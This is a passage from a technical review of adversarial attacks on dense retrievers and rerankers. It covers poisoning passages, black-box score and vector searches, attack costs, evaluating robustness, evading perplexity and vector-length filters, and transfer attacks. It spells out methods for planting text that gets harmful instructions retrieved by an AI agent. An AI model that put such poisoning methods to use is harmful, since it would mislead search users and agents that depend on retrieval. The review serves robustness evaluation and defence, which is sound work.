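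The first five models are single-vector retrievers, giving 35 retriever-dataset pairs. In 32 of these, the strings scored higher on average than the best relevant passages. The exceptions are BGE-base, Qwen3-0.6B and BGE-M3, all on ArguAna. For BGE-M3, the success rate on ArguAna was low because the best relevant passages scored higher there (0.76, against 0.53 to 0.65 on the other datasets). The strings scored about as high as they did elsewhere (0.70, against 0.69 to 0.73).

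ColBERTv2 was much more resistant. The relevant passages had the higher average score on five of the seven datasets. ColBERTv2 matches each part of the query separately, and it is harder to match every part with a single string. But the test bans query words, which are the easiest way to match those parts, so the ban may account for some of the resistance. Gupta doesn't treat the architecture as the proven cause, because the models differ in other ways too.

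Random strings almost never outscored the relevant passages, so text doesn't score high just because it is strange. On SciFact, even attack strings made only of digits and symbols succeeded for 37.9% to 56.6% of queries on three retrievers.

An attacker who can use the query's words doesn't need this search. On SciFact, strings that only repeated those words succeeded for 96.9% to 99.2% of queries, compared with 85.2% to 98.4% for the optimised strings in the same test. NONSENSE is therefore more useful for testing what similarity scores mean than for estimating the worst case. It shows that a text can score higher than real evidence without containing the query's words or any readable content.

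### Vectors from a commercial provider

Providers such as OpenAI sell access to their embedding models. A customer sends texts, gets back their vectors, and can compute the similarity between any two of them. Chang and colleagues use these similarities to optimise a short prefix that gets a harmful instruction retrieved for one known query.

Their search is an adaptation of the cross-entropy method, a general technique for optimising something that can only be measured. The program keeps a separate set of probabilities for each position in the prefix, and every token starts out equally likely. In each of 30 rounds, it draws 5,000 prefixes at random from these probabilities, scores them and selects the best 1,000. It then updates the probability of each token at each position:

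new probability = 0.45 × old probability + 0.55 × share of the best 1,000 with that token there

Suppose the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, so each starts with a probability of 0.00002. A token that appears at a given position in just one of the best 1,000 prefixes rises to about 0.00056, which makes it 28 times as likely to be drawn there in the next round. A token that appears in none of them falls to 0.000009. Over the rounds, the program increasingly builds prefixes from tokens that appeared in the best earlier ones.

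Chang and colleagues prove that the search finds a nearly optimal prefix with high probability if each token adds a fixed amount to the score, regardless of the other tokens. Real embedding models don't meet this condition exactly, because they process each token in the context of the others. The proof therefore doesn't guarantee that a failed search came close to the best prefix.

Longer prefixes worked much better. On GTE-ModernBERT, averaged over eleven datasets, three-token prefixes got the planted text into the top five for 28.4% of queries, compared with 63.0% for five tokens and 94.1% for ten. On MS MARCO, the rates were 7.9%, 35.3% and 74.0%.

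The prefixes also worked after some changes to the query. In a test with ten questions about a company's emails, an AI agent rewrote the user's question before searching. Prefixes optimised on the original questions still got the planted email into the top five at least 98% of the time. For one of the harmful instructions, copying the question instead of using an optimised prefix succeeded only 56% to 63% of the time.

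Chang and colleagues describe the attack as near-perfect on all eight models tested on FiQA, and conclude that stronger models are no safer. They report a success rate of 97.8% on GTE-ModernBERT, but 80% on the OpenAI model.

The evidence supports this conclusion for known queries, but it can't show which models resist best, because an attack that almost always succeeds hides the differences between them. With three tokens instead of ten, the success rate on GTE-ModernBERT was only 31.6%, so comparing models at that length would be more informative.

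Vectors also reduce the work of attacking queries whose wording the attacker doesn't know, because the attacker can compare each draft with the mean vector of the sample queries instead of getting a separate score for each one.

Ben-Tov and Sharif used this in TROPT to attack OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, the other retriever in their rerun of the Harry Potter attack. Their program repeatedly replaces a short run of tokens with random ones and keeps the changes that bring the passage closer to the mean query.

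The attack on the OpenAI model, which didn't use the model's weights, succeeded about as often as GASLITE did on E5 with gradients. Both success rates were between 72% and 76%. Keeping the weights secret therefore didn't protect the OpenAI model from an attacker targeting a whole subject. Because the two attacks ran on different models, this comparison doesn't measure how much gradients would help on either one.

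### What the attacks cost

The table gives the number of requests that an attacker has to send to the target model or search system.

| Attack | What the attacker observes | Requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copying the query | Nothing | None |
| EMPRA | Nothing, or the top result | None, or one |
| SentAttack | The top ten results | 11 per training query, plus those for the target query |
| NONSENSE | Similarity scores | Up to 50,000 per target query |
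| Cross-entropy search | Vectors | Up to 150,000 per target query |

Despite the large numbers at the bottom, these attacks can be cheap and fast. Chang and colleagues paid $0.21 per target query for the OpenAI model and one of Voyage's, and at most $0.76 for Alibaba's. For open models, the search took 1.6 minutes for Contriever and 7.6 minutes for the smallest Qwen3-Embedding on a single H100 graphics card. Gupta optimised 256 strings at a time in about two hours on average, or roughly 30 seconds per string.

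Who receives the requests matters more than their price. An attacker who knows which commercial model a search system uses can send all 150,000 requests to the model's provider. The search system's operator sees nothing until the finished passage arrives, so it can't stop the attack by limiting the number of searches.

The attack is much harder for someone who can only use the search system itself. The system scores only texts already in its collection, so the attacker would have to plant each draft and wait for the system to index it. NONSENSE would need up to 50,000 such edits for one query. Gupta ran the models directly, so the results show how much an attacker can learn from scores, but not that a live search engine would provide scores as readily.

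### Successes and failures

A successful black-box attack gives a lower bound on worst-case vulnerability, just as a white-box attack does. It also shows that an attacker with less access can do at least that much damage, which a white-box result can't show because the attack might depend on the gradients.

A failed black-box attack is harder to interpret. The model may be robust, or the attacker may have searched too little or in the wrong way. On the fine-tuned version of E5, adding one copy of the query to a random passage never got it into the top five, but adding three copies succeeded 46.8% of the time. The success rate of NONSENSE more than quadrupled between 1,000 and 50,000 proposals, and even the final rate depends on arbitrary choices such as the starting text. In a separate test on SciFact, starting from a row of a's instead of punctuation raised the success rate on BGE-base from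 85.2% to 91.4%.

A model can easily seem robust when the attack is limited, as Chang and colleagues' tests on an OpenAI model show. They optimised a prefix for the start of the planted text and then moved it further in. Most models still retrieved the text more than half the time, but on the OpenAI model the success rate fell from 80% to nearly 0% when the prefix started at position 20. When they optimised the tokens for the end of the text instead, the attack succeeded for 60% of queries.

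## When does a failed attack show that a model is robust?

A failed attack is stronger evidence of robustness the more likely the attack was to succeed on a vulnerable model. Suppose an evaluator thinks a retriever is equally likely to be robust or vulnerable, and runs an attack that succeeds on 30% of vulnerable retrievers. If the attack fails, the probability that the retriever is robust rises from 50% to 59%, because 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7) ≈ 0.59. If the attack succeeds on 95% of vulnerable retrievers, a failure raises the probability to 95%. Nobody knows these success rates for attacks on retrievers, but evaluators can look for faults in an attack that would lower its rate.

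In image classification, defences that were broken soon after publication showed that an attack can fail even when the model isn't robust. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from a single conference. Seven relied mainly on making the gradients useless to an attacker, and new attacks broke six of them completely and one partly. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini, Athalye and colleagues recommended checks that can expose a faulty attack. For example, success should rise with the attack budget and reach 100% when the budget has no limit, and an attacker with the model's weights should do at least as well as one without them.

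Many later papers included adaptive attacks, which the evaluator redesigns for the defence being tested. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still broke thirteen published defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, although most of the original papers had included an adaptive attack. A failed adaptive attack can therefore also be too weak to show that a model is robust.

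### Stopping too early

The simplest reason an attack can fail on a model that isn't robust is that the search stopped before it found a passage that works. Gupta tracked the average score of the NONSENSE strings, which a score-only search builds one character at a time, on 15 retriever-dataset pairs. After 1,000 proposed changes, the strings' average had overtaken that of the best relevant passages on only one pair. When the search ended at 50,000 proposals, it had done so on 14. The slowest of those 14, Contriever on ArguAna, took 10,300 proposals.

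A short search can also hide differences between models. After 1,000 proposals, the success rates on BGE-base and Contriever were nearly the same (16.2% and 16.6%). After 50,000, they were 78.3% and 90.8%.

In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) also found that small attack budgets can make models look more robust than they are. They attacked retrievers, rerankers and reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. For retrievers and rerankers, the attack edits an irrelevant passage until it ranks first. At each step, it tries 16 edits of each of 16 versions of the passage and keeps the best 16 results. It runs for up to 512 steps, so a single attack can score about 131,000 candidates.

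Tamber and colleagues report the average number of steps to success alongside the success rate, counting each failed attack as 512 steps. The average can distinguish between two models on which every attack succeeds, if attacks take an average of 20 steps on one and 200 on the other. But it understates the resistance of the models that are hardest to attack, because an attack that would have needed 5,000 steps also counts as 512.

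An evaluator can run the attack until the score stops rising, then repeat it from different starting texts. A weak search method may still miss higher-scoring passages, so it helps to try a second method too.

### Gradients and objectives that mislead

A correct gradient can be too small to help the attacker. Suppose a reranker outputs the probability that a passage is relevant, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z is the model's raw score. The gradient of p is the gradient of z multiplied by p(1 − p). For an irrelevant passage with z = −12, this factor is about 0.000006.

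In exact arithmetic, the factor wouldn't affect HotFlip, because it shrinks the estimates for all tokens equally and leaves their order unchanged. But many models run in 16-bit arithmetic, which can round such small numbers to zero. The attack then has no basis for choosing a token, and it may stop improving even if the model is easy to fool. Optimising z instead of p avoids this problem. A search that uses only scores is a good independent check on the gradients, if it also uses z.

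An attack can also fail because it optimises the wrong quantity. Yin and colleagues' gradient attacks rarely moved a product up the reranker's list, but they optimised the text for the recommendation that came afterwards. Thornton's first attack on hybrid search ignored the keyword score and never succeeded.

Recording both the objective and the success rate during an attack helps explain why it failed. If the objective stops rising early, the search is probably too weak, or it has reached the highest value that any text can produce. If the objective keeps rising but the planted passage doesn't move up the rankings, the attacker is probably optimising the wrong objective.

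### Tokens that change when written as text

Some attacks on retrievers find an effective list of tokens, but the retriever splits the finished text into different tokens, as BERT does with "disercitia". The retriever then computes a different vector from the one the attacker optimised. For some token lists, no text exists that the retriever would split into those tokens.

Ben-Tov and Sharif show how large this effect can be. They attacked 50 known MS MARCO queries with one passage each, and every passage began with a fixed message. The table gives the percentage of passages that reached the top ten with each of three endings: a copy of the query, text produced by Zhong and colleagues' HotFlip attack, and text produced by GASLITE, which discards token lists that the conversion would change.

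| Retriever | Copied query | HotFlip | GASLITE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contriever | 96.1 | 49.0 | 100 |
| E5 | 58.8 | 35.3 | 100 |
| GTR-T5 | 56.9 | 27.5 | 100 |
| Contriever-MS | 58.8 | 72.5 | 100 |
| Arctic | 90.2 | 100 | 100 |
| MiniLM | 33.3 | 100 | 100 |

On the first three retrievers, an attack with full access to the weights did worse than pasting in the query. Ben-Tov and Sharif attribute the HotFlip attack's poor results mainly to changed tokens. On E5, 33.3% of the passages ranked first and only another 2% made the rest of the top ten. This split fits their explanation, since one would expect it if some passages kept their tokens and others didn't.

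The fault also distorts comparisons between models. In the HotFlip column, MiniLM appears far more vulnerable than E5. But under GASLITE, the two were equally vulnerable to attacks on known queries, and E5 was more vulnerable to attacks on whole concepts.

Another problem is that the HotFlip attack often chooses reserved markers, such as the one that stands for a hidden word in BERT's training. Many systems treat a marker typed by a user as ordinary characters, which would change the passage's tokens again. Ben-Tov and Sharif didn't apply this safeguard in their tests, so the attack might do even worse against a real system.

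Changed tokens explain only part of HotFlip's weakness. When Ben-Tov and Sharif fed the optimised tokens directly to the retriever, HotFlip's success rate rose but stayed below GASLITE's. With both faults present and one planted passage per concept, HotFlip reached Contriever's top ten for 2.4% of unseen queries, compared with 99.9% for GASLITE. Someone who had run only HotFlip could have concluded that Contriever was robust, although it is one of the most vulnerable retrievers.

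Evaluators can catch the fault by converting each finished passage to text, tokenising that text, and comparing the result with the original tokens. Papers should also state whether they measured success on the text or on the optimised tokens.

### Separating the search from the objective

Ben-Tov and Sharif simulate a "perfect" attack that plants ideal vectors instead of text, which helps to explain why a real attack's success rate is low. The gap between GASLITE's success rate and the simulation's comes from having to find text. Some of this gap may be unavoidable, because there may be no text with the required vector. The gap between the simulation's success rate and 100% has other causes, such as the number of passages, the way the attack groups the queries, and the choice of average similarity as the objective.

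The table compares the simulation with two real attacks in the all-queries setting. It gives the percentage of unseen MS MARCO queries that have a planted passage or vector in their top ten results when 100 are planted.

| Retriever | HotFlip | GASLITE | Ideal vectors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arctic | 2.1 | 18.6 | 81.1 |
| E5 | 1.4 | 9.5 | 47.1 |
| ANCE | 5.1 | 12.9 | 39.0 |
| mMPNet | 1.2 | 5.7 | 18.5 |
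| GTR-T5 | 0.0 | 3.4 | 11.5 |
| MiniLM | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

MiniLM's low rate is the most convincing evidence of robustness in the table. Even the ideal vectors reached the top ten for only 1.3% of queries, so a better search for the same targets would probably gain little. However, they reached the top 100 for 10.3% of queries, which would matter if a reranker processed that many results.

A success rate of zero can be weak evidence that a model is robust. Against GTR-T5, HotFlip never reached the top ten and reached the top 100 for only 0.04% of queries. With the same number of passages, GASLITE reached the top 100 for 27.3% of queries, and the ideal vectors did so for 53.7%.

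In the concept setting, GASLITE reached most of the simulated success rate on every model, so the search limited the attack much less there. The largest remaining gains would have to come from using more passages or choosing better targets.

Ben-Tov and Sharif call the simulation an approximate upper bound, but a real attack can exceed it, because a search that misses the ideal vector may find another that wins more queries. On dot-product models, real adversarial passages can also have longer vectors than the simulated ones, and on Contriever-MS the real attack sometimes outperformed the simulation. The simulated rate isn't a lower bound on vulnerability either, because an attacker can't plant a vector that no text produces. It can help interpret a low score, but it can't prove that a model is safe.

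### Qwen3 under three attacks

Published results make Qwen3-Embedding look both very robust and very vulnerable. Li and colleagues' attacks on the 8-billion-parameter version succeeded for at most 11.0% of queries on any dataset. On the 0.6-billion-parameter version, GASLITE reached the top ten for every known query. Also on this version, Gupta's nonsense strings outscored the best judged passage for 42.2% to 95.3% of queries, depending on the dataset.

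The studies differ in query setting, search method, budget and model size. No experiment varies all four separately on Qwen3, but existing results suggest how much each can matter. Each row below lists a change that raises the attack's success rate.

| What changes | Attack and retriever | From | To |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Query setting: one concept to one known query | GASLITE on Qwen3-0.6B, MS MARCO | 43.0% | 100% |
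| Query setting: all queries to one known query | GASLITE on MiniLM, MS MARCO | 0.9% | 100% |
| Search method: HotFlip to GASLITE | All queries on E5, MS MARCO | 1.4% | 9.5% |
| Budget: 10 to 50 passages | HotFlip on Qwen3-8B, all HotpotQA queries | 0.8% | 11.0% |
| Model size: 8 to 0.6 billion parameters | HotFlip on Qwen3, all HotpotQA queries | 11.0% | 25.1% |

The contradiction probably arises mostly because some attacks target all queries and others target a known query. MiniLM was almost unaffected by 100 passages aimed at all queries, but it failed every time against one passage aimed at a known query. This comparison understates the effect of the query setting, because the attacks on known queries used fewer passages.

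Passages with the query copied into them also reached Qwen3-0.6B's top ten every time, and they ranked first slightly more often than GASLITE's, so the search method can't be the main reason for the 100% on known queries. GASLITE's passages had a higher average similarity to the query (0.94 against 0.91), but their similarities varied more.

Gupta's results show that the vulnerability doesn't depend on copying, because the strings couldn't contain the query's longer words. Outscoring the best judged passage is easier than ranking first, but the strings' median rank in the full collection was still 1 on six of the seven datasets and 4 on the other, ArguAna.

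Model size and budget also matter, but less. The difference in cutoffs doesn't explain the contradiction, because Li and colleagues counted the top 20 and Ben-Tov and Sharif only the top ten, which by itself would give Li and colleagues the higher success rate.

Two experiments would settle most of the remaining questions: an attack on known queries against the eight-billion-parameter version, and a GASLITE attack on the small version in the all-queries setting. Until then, the low rates are evidence that Qwen3-8B resists a few dozen HotFlip passages aimed at all queries, but they provide almost no evidence about how it would handle an attacker who targets one query.

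### Reading GTE's 0%

GTE's result is harder to interpret because HotFlip never worked against it in tests with five random seeds on each of three datasets and either 10 or 50 passages. Li and colleagues call this perfect resistance and recommend GTE, along with ReasonIR, where white-box poisoning is a main concern.

Chance isn't a plausible explanation for the 0.0% success rate, because the datasets have between 3,452 and 7,405 test queries, and a rate that rounds to 0.0% means at most three successful queries in an average run. The result is also somewhat useful for comparison, since the same procedure worked at least occasionally on the seven other retrievers. But all five seeds used the same method, so a flaw in that method could affect every run, and HotFlip's 0.0% on GTR-T5 turned out to be misleading.

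Li and colleagues couldn't find the cause of GTE's apparent robustness. GTE processes each token using the tokens both before and after it, whereas most models of this kind use only those before it. They converted Qwen3-0.6B to the same design and fine-tuned it on MS MARCO, but this didn't consistently improve its robustness. They note that the conversion may need much more training to help, and that GTE's developers haven't published enough detail to explain the model's behaviour. Since the cause is unknown, it remains possible that HotFlip simply works badly on GTE.

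Several further tests would help to decide, starting with the cheapest:

1. Copy a known query into a passage and check where it ranks. If copying succeeds and HotFlip fails on the same query, the HotFlip attack is faulty or too weak.
2. Convert the HotFlip passages to text and back, and confirm that GTE gives them the same vectors during the search and in the index. GTE takes its vector from the last token, so even a different ending could change the result.
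3. Add ideal vectors to the index. This requires only the query vectors and k-means. If 50 ideal vectors reach the top 20 for many queries, GTE's geometry doesn't protect it, and the attack failed because it couldn't find suitable text. If they reach it for almost none, the 0% becomes much better evidence for the all-queries setting.
4. Run a stronger gradient attack, such as GASLITE or a well-tuned version of GCG, against known queries and single concepts as well as all queries.
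5. Run a search that uses only similarity scores. If it beats the gradient attacks, GTE's gradients are misleading them.
6. Increase the passage length, the number of passages and the number of steps until success stops rising.

The outcome may well differ by setting. GTE could resist attacks aimed at all queries, as MiniLM does, and still rank a planted passage first for any query that the attacker knows. If all these attacks failed, GTE would be an exception among the retrievers tested so far, though an untried attack might still succeed.

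### Filters against attackers who know about them

Operators can try to filter out adversarial passages before indexing them, but a filter must be tested as carefully as a model. Testing it with attacks that weren't designed to evade it shows only that it stops attackers who don't know about it. Ben-Tov and Sharif tested two filters with ten planted passages per concept, first with standard GASLITE passages and then with versions adapted to each filter. They set both thresholds so that the filters would remove no ordinary passages.

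The perplexity filter, tested on E5, removes text to which a language model assigns very low probability. It worked well against normal GASLITE passages, which end in 100 tokens of near-gibberish. Ben-Tov and Sharif also tried three ways of adapting the attack to evade the filter, and the adapted attacks kept most of their success rate after filtering.

The easiest way to lower the perplexity was to shorten the optimised ending to ten tokens, because the logarithm of perplexity is an average over all the tokens in a passage. Suppose the attacker's message has 25 tokens that each contribute 3, and the tokens in the ending each contribute 9. The average is 7.8 with an ending of 100 tokens and 4.7 with an ending of ten. One of the short endings about Harry Potter reads "So wizard tickets ideally ages Radcliffe trilogy typically 194 movies".

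Another version chose new tokens only from the 1% that the language model GPT-2 considered most likely at each position. The most elaborate version added a perplexity penalty to this restriction and maximised

J(p) − α log PPL(p)

Here J(p) is the usual similarity to the mean query, PPL(p) is the passage's perplexity and α sets the balance between them. Ben-Tov and Sharif set α = 0.025, so a drop of 1 in log-perplexity offsets a loss of 0.025 in similarity. GPT-2 and the retriever normally split text into different tokens, so they trained a copy of GPT-2 with BERT's tokeniser. This let them combine the gradients of both models at each token.

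The resulting passages are grammatical in places but make little sense. One describes a Harry Potter character with the words "He is a fire lizard (Lionel rabbit)". A human reader would notice this even in passages that evade a perplexity filter. A stricter filter threshold would catch more of these passages but also remove some ordinary text.

The filter on vector length held up better. On Contriever-MS, it caught the standard GASLITE passages and limited the adapted attack, which penalised long vectors, to success on 9.6% of queries. As Ben-Tov and Sharif strengthened the penalty, the attack's success fell sharply once its vectors were about as short as the longest ordinary ones.

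The filter made the attack much harder, but 9.6% is only a lower bound. Ideal vectors of ordinary length did far better on the same model, so much of the filter's apparent protection may come from the difficulty of finding the right text.

Newer filters need to be tested with attacks designed around the signals they use. RAGMask looks for tokens whose removal sharply changes a passage's similarity, so an adaptive attacker would spread the effect over many tokens. RAGPart splits documents into fragments and combines the fragments' vectors, so an attacker could optimise each fragment. ProGRank looks for passages whose match with the query is unstable under small random changes, so an attacker could optimise the passage under the same changes. Each of these attacks has to satisfy an extra condition, so it may succeed less often than an ordinary attack on a system without the filter. The adaptive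 attack's success rate is the one to report for the filtered system.

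## How well do attacks made on one model work on another?

In a transfer attack, the attacker optimises text on a surrogate model and plants it unchanged in a system that runs a different model. In a direct transfer, the surrogate is a ready-made model that the attacker downloads, so the attack needs no contact with the target. The attacker can instead train a surrogate to imitate the target, which requires many of the target's ranked lists. Published success rates range from below 1% to almost as high as a white-box attack's, and the choice of surrogate explains only part of this range.

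### Training a surrogate to imitate the target

An imitation attack has six steps:

1. The attacker sends the target a large set of queries, for example from a public dataset.
2. They save the ranked list that comes back for each query.
3. They turn the lists into preference pairs. If document A ranks above document B, the surrogate should also score A above B. A list of ten documents gives up to 45 pairs.
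4. They train an open model until it reproduces most of these preferences.
5. They attack this surrogate with gradients, as in a white-box attack.
6. They plant the resulting text where the target will index it.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks against Dense Retrieval Models*, used this approach to attack the retriever in a two-stage system. The attacker saw only the final list, after reranking. For each query, they treated the top document as relevant and the others on the list as irrelevant, and added documents from other queries' lists as further irrelevant examples. They then trained a BERT encoder to minimise

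L = −log( s⁺ / (s⁺ + Σ s⁻) )

Here s⁺ is the surrogate's score for the top document and each s⁻ is its score for an irrelevant one. If the top document scores 6 and three others score 2, 1 and 1, the fraction is 0.6 and the loss is 0.51. The loss falls when the top document's score rises or the others' scores fall. This version uses only part of each list, since swapping the documents in second and ninetieth place would leave the training data unchanged.

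The surrogate was nearly as good at search as the retriever it imitated. On MS MARCO's full documents, its mean reciprocal rank was 38.6 out of 100, compared with 41.7 for the retriever, and on passages the scores were 36.9 and 39.8. These scores don't show how similar the two models' rankings are, because both could rank the relevant document highly and still differ on every other result. The overlap between their top-ten lists would measure this more directly.

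### What imitation attacks achieved

Two imitation attacks from 2022 targeted rerankers. PRADA, the synonym attack by Wu and colleagues, keeps a synonym only if the document then rises in the target's own ranking, so it isn't a pure transfer attack. In *Order-Disorder*, Liu, Kang and colleagues (2022) trained an imitation of a passage reranker and used its gradients to write a trigger of a few tokens that lifts a passage above a rival. They also optimized the triggers to read fluently and fit the surrounding text. They report that the triggers worked on a range of rerankers.

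Both methods did worse against a dense retriever. For each of 500 MS MARCO queries, Liu and colleagues chose texts outside the retriever's shortlist, which held 100 results for full documents and 1,000 for passages. The table gives the percentage of these texts that entered the shortlist after being edited.

| Attack | Documents | Passages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger from *Order-Disorder* | 43.1 | 38.6 |
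| PRADA | 50.9 | 46.4 |
| Overwriting text with query words | 61.1 | 52.0 |
| Liu and colleagues, with a trained surrogate | 69.9 | 60.5 |
| Liu and colleagues, with the target's weights | 71.1 | 61.6 |

The new attack clusters the shortlisted results, then replaces words in the document with synonyms that move it towards those clusters and away from its current neighbours. It could replace 50 words in a document or 20 in a passage.

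The transfer ratio is a transfer attack's success rate divided by the white-box rate on the same target. Here it is 0.98 for both documents and passages, so having the target's weights made almost no difference to this attack. But both versions could only swap in synonyms, and a white-box attack that could use any token might have succeeded much more often than 71.1% of the time. The conditions also favoured transfer, because the surrogate was a BERT-style encoder imitating another one and was trained on results from the same collection.

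Overwriting part of the text with query words, which requires no model, got 61.1% of the documents onto the shortlist. Synonyms chosen using the surrogate did only about nine percentage points better. The gap was wider for documents that started outside the top 1,000, where the surrogate attack succeeded 50.2% of the time and query words 35.8%. The synonyms were also harder to detect. A spam filter at its strictest setting caught 44.1% of the documents with synonyms and 90.1% of those with added query words.

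### Between a reranker and a retriever

An attack can also fail to transfer between the two stages of one search system. When Liu and colleagues ran PRADA against the reranker, it raised the rank of nearly all the documents. They then gave the same edited documents to the retriever, which ranked 55.7% of them lower than the originals and dropped 38.6% from its top 100. In the real pipeline, the dropped documents would never have reached the reranker. The retriever dropped fewer of the documents edited with *Order-Disorder* triggers (22.1%).

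Attacks on the retriever didn't work well on the reranker either. The documents that Liu and colleagues' own attack had pushed into the retriever's top 100 ranked 79th on average after reranking, and only 2.1% reached the top ten. They attribute the poor transfer to differences in how the two models compare texts.

### Direct transfer when the attack targets all queries

Adversarial passages optimised with HotFlip to target all queries almost never work on another model. In their 2025 reproduction, Li and colleagues optimised 10 or 50 passages on each of seven BERT-style retrievers and tested them on the other six. Most success rates on Natural Questions were 0.0%, with minimal effects in rare cases, and results on MS MARCO were similar. One of the seven models, Contriever-MS, is a fine-tuned version of another, Contriever, so the attacks transferred poorly even between closely related models.

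In 2026, Li and colleagues repeated the test with eight mostly larger retrievers, 50 passages, three datasets and five random seeds. For every pair of different models, attacks made on one succeeded against the other for less than 1% of queries. The contrast is clearest for Contriever, because attacks using its own weights had succeeded for 89.3% to 99.5% of queries. Its transfer ratio was at most about 0.01.

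For some of the other targets, a rate below 1% is weak evidence about transfer, because white-box attacks on them rarely succeeded either. Across eight models and three datasets, the white-box attack succeeded for less than 1% of queries in 7 of the 24 cases, including all three for GTE. Passages optimised on GTE are also a poor test of transfer to other models, since they rarely worked on GTE itself.

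The 2025 study suggests that HotFlip transfers badly because it relies heavily on the source model's gradients and token embeddings differ between models. Reliance on gradients can't be the whole explanation, because strings found without them also transfer badly.

### Direct transfer when the attacker knows the query

Gupta optimised nonsense strings for known queries using only similarity scores, then tested them on two other retrievers. The table gives the percentage of queries for which the string outscored the new retriever's best judged passage. On the retrievers they were optimised for, the strings outscored the best judged passage for 44.1% to 98.8% of queries.

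| Optimised on → tested on | SciFact | SciDocs | FiQA | ArguAna | NFCorpus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| E5 → BGE-base | 8.6 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 22.3 |
| E5 → Contriever | 5.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 12.5 |
| BGE-base → E5 | 8.6 | 9.0 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 32.0 |
| BGE-base → Contriever | 3.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 11.3 |
| Contriever → E5 | 15.6 | 12.5 | 4.3 | 1.2 | 35.2 |
| Contriever → BGE-base | 6.6 | 1.2 | 2.7 | 0.4 | 19.9 |

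Despite these low rates, the attacks transferred substantially, though not fully. On SciFact, which has 5,183 documents, random strings had an average rank of about 1,480 on E5, while strings optimised on Contriever averaged 60. The optimised strings clearly had features that raise scores on both models, but usually not by enough to outrank a relevant passage.

On E5, a random string scored 0.742 on average, the best relevant passage 0.838 and a string optimised on E5 itself 0.902. To match the best relevant passage, a string optimised on another model would need 60% of the gain that direct optimisation achieves over a random string, because (0.838 − 0.742) / (0.902 − 0.742) = 0.6. On BGE-base, it would need 78%, so a string that kept half of the gain would score below the best relevant passage on both models.

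NFCorpus is the exception partly because its best relevant passages are easier to outscore: they score lower than those of the other four collections on all three models. Success there also has less practical effect. On E5, strings optimised on Contriever outscored the best judged passage for 35.2% of NFCorpus queries, but their average rank was 97, so many would have been too far down the list for anyone to see.

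Chang and colleagues got much better transfer on FiQA with their ten-token prefixes for known queries. The prefixes transferred well among four models of the Qwen family, three open and one proprietary, but unevenly between families. Prefixes optimised on the smallest Qwen3-Embedding model worked on OpenAI's model for only 10% of queries. Those optimised on OpenAI's model worked for an average of 74% of queries across the eight models tested, including OpenAI's own, and for more than 60% on every model except Contriever.

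The difference between the two studies may come from the words each attack could use. Gupta banned the query's words, whereas Chang and colleagues let their search choose any token, including the query's words and close synonyms. Such words raise relevance scores to some degree in every retriever. Testing a plain copy of the query on the same eight models would show how much of the 74% depends on the optimisation.

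Contriever is among the easiest retrievers to attack with its own weights, but text transferred from other models did badly on it in the 2026 study by Li and colleagues and in both known-query studies. White-box attacks on Contriever usually exploit its long vectors, and an attacker working on another model has no reason to look for text that produces them. However, this can't explain the results of Gupta or Chang and colleagues, because both scored passages by cosine similarity, which ignores vector length.

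### Hiding a document from models the attacker has never queried

*Someone Hid It!* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) appears to contradict the pessimistic results on direct transfer. Its attack hides a document by adding ten tokens to the end, as someone editing a wiki page could, without knowing the target model, the user's query or the rest of the collection.

The attack starts by using a language model to write several queries that the document might answer. It then alternates between two searches based on GCG. One changes the ten added tokens to make the document less similar to the queries, and the other changes the queries to make them more similar to the document again. The second search is meant to stop the tokens from working only against the original wording of the queries.

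The surrogate was Qwen1.5-4B, a general language model with no retrieval training. Li, Cao and colleagues tested the edited documents on seven retrievers, using four collections of difficult questions about economics, psychology, biology and robotics. The table gives the percentage of relevant documents in the top 50, averaged over the collections. The last column is for a comparison attack, in which a language model was given the real query and generated tokens intended to make the document rank lower.

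| Retriever | Unedited | Optimised tokens | Tokens written by a language model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 44.2 | 37.5 | 49.4 |
| E5-Mistral | 39.6 | 35.4 | 43.7 |
| Jina-v3 | 43.4 | 40.8 | 45.7 |
| SFR-Embedding-Mistral | 42.8 | 40.5 | 46.2 |
| EmbeddingGemma | 41.9 | 39.9 | 45.9 |
| Granite-R2 | 33.4 | 32.3 | 35.6 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 33.3 | 32.9 | 36.2 |

The effect is fairly consistent but small. Even on Qwen1.5-7B, the model most closely related to the surrogate, the attack made the retriever miss only about 15% of the relevant documents it would otherwise have found. On Qwen3-0.6B, from a later generation of the same family, the figure was about 1%. Li, Cao and colleagues suggest that Qwen3's developers may have trained it to resist such edits, but they don't test this.

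They also checked cases in which the added tokens lowered a document's similarity to its query on the surrogate. The similarity also fell on the target in 59% to 80% of these cases, depending on the collection, but it fell by at least 0.05 in only 0.9% to 7.6%.

The attack worked best when it used very little of the surrogate. By default, it compares only the vectors that Qwen1.5-4B looks up for individual tokens, before the model processes them in context. This version lowered the figure for Qwen1.5-7B from 44.2% to 37.5%. When Li, Cao and colleagues used Qwen1.5-4B's final output instead, the figure fell only to 43.4%. The default version may simply be finding words unrelated to the document's subject, which would dilute its meaning for almost any retriever. In one example, the tokens added to a biology text included the programming and networking terms "basicConfig", "Javadoc" and "SNMP".

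If dilution is the main cause, ten random programming terms might work about as well. None of the three attacks in the main comparison was a random suffix, so we don't know how much the optimisation contributed.

### Is it easier to transfer demotion than promotion?

There is a geometric reason to expect demotion to transfer more easily. To promote a document, an attacker has to move its vector towards the query, but to demote it, almost any other direction will do. Suppose a document's vector has length one and a similarity of 0.8 to the query. If an edit adds a component of length a at right angles to both vectors, the new similarity is

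0.8 / √(1 + a²)

With a = 0.5, the similarity falls to 0.72. The attacker can cause this drop without knowing the edit's direction in the target model's space. A random edit is very unlikely to promote a document, because in 768 dimensions the cosine between a random direction and the query is typically only about 0.04. Real models don't simply add the vectors of a document and an edit, but unrelated text probably still demotes documents more easily than it promotes them.

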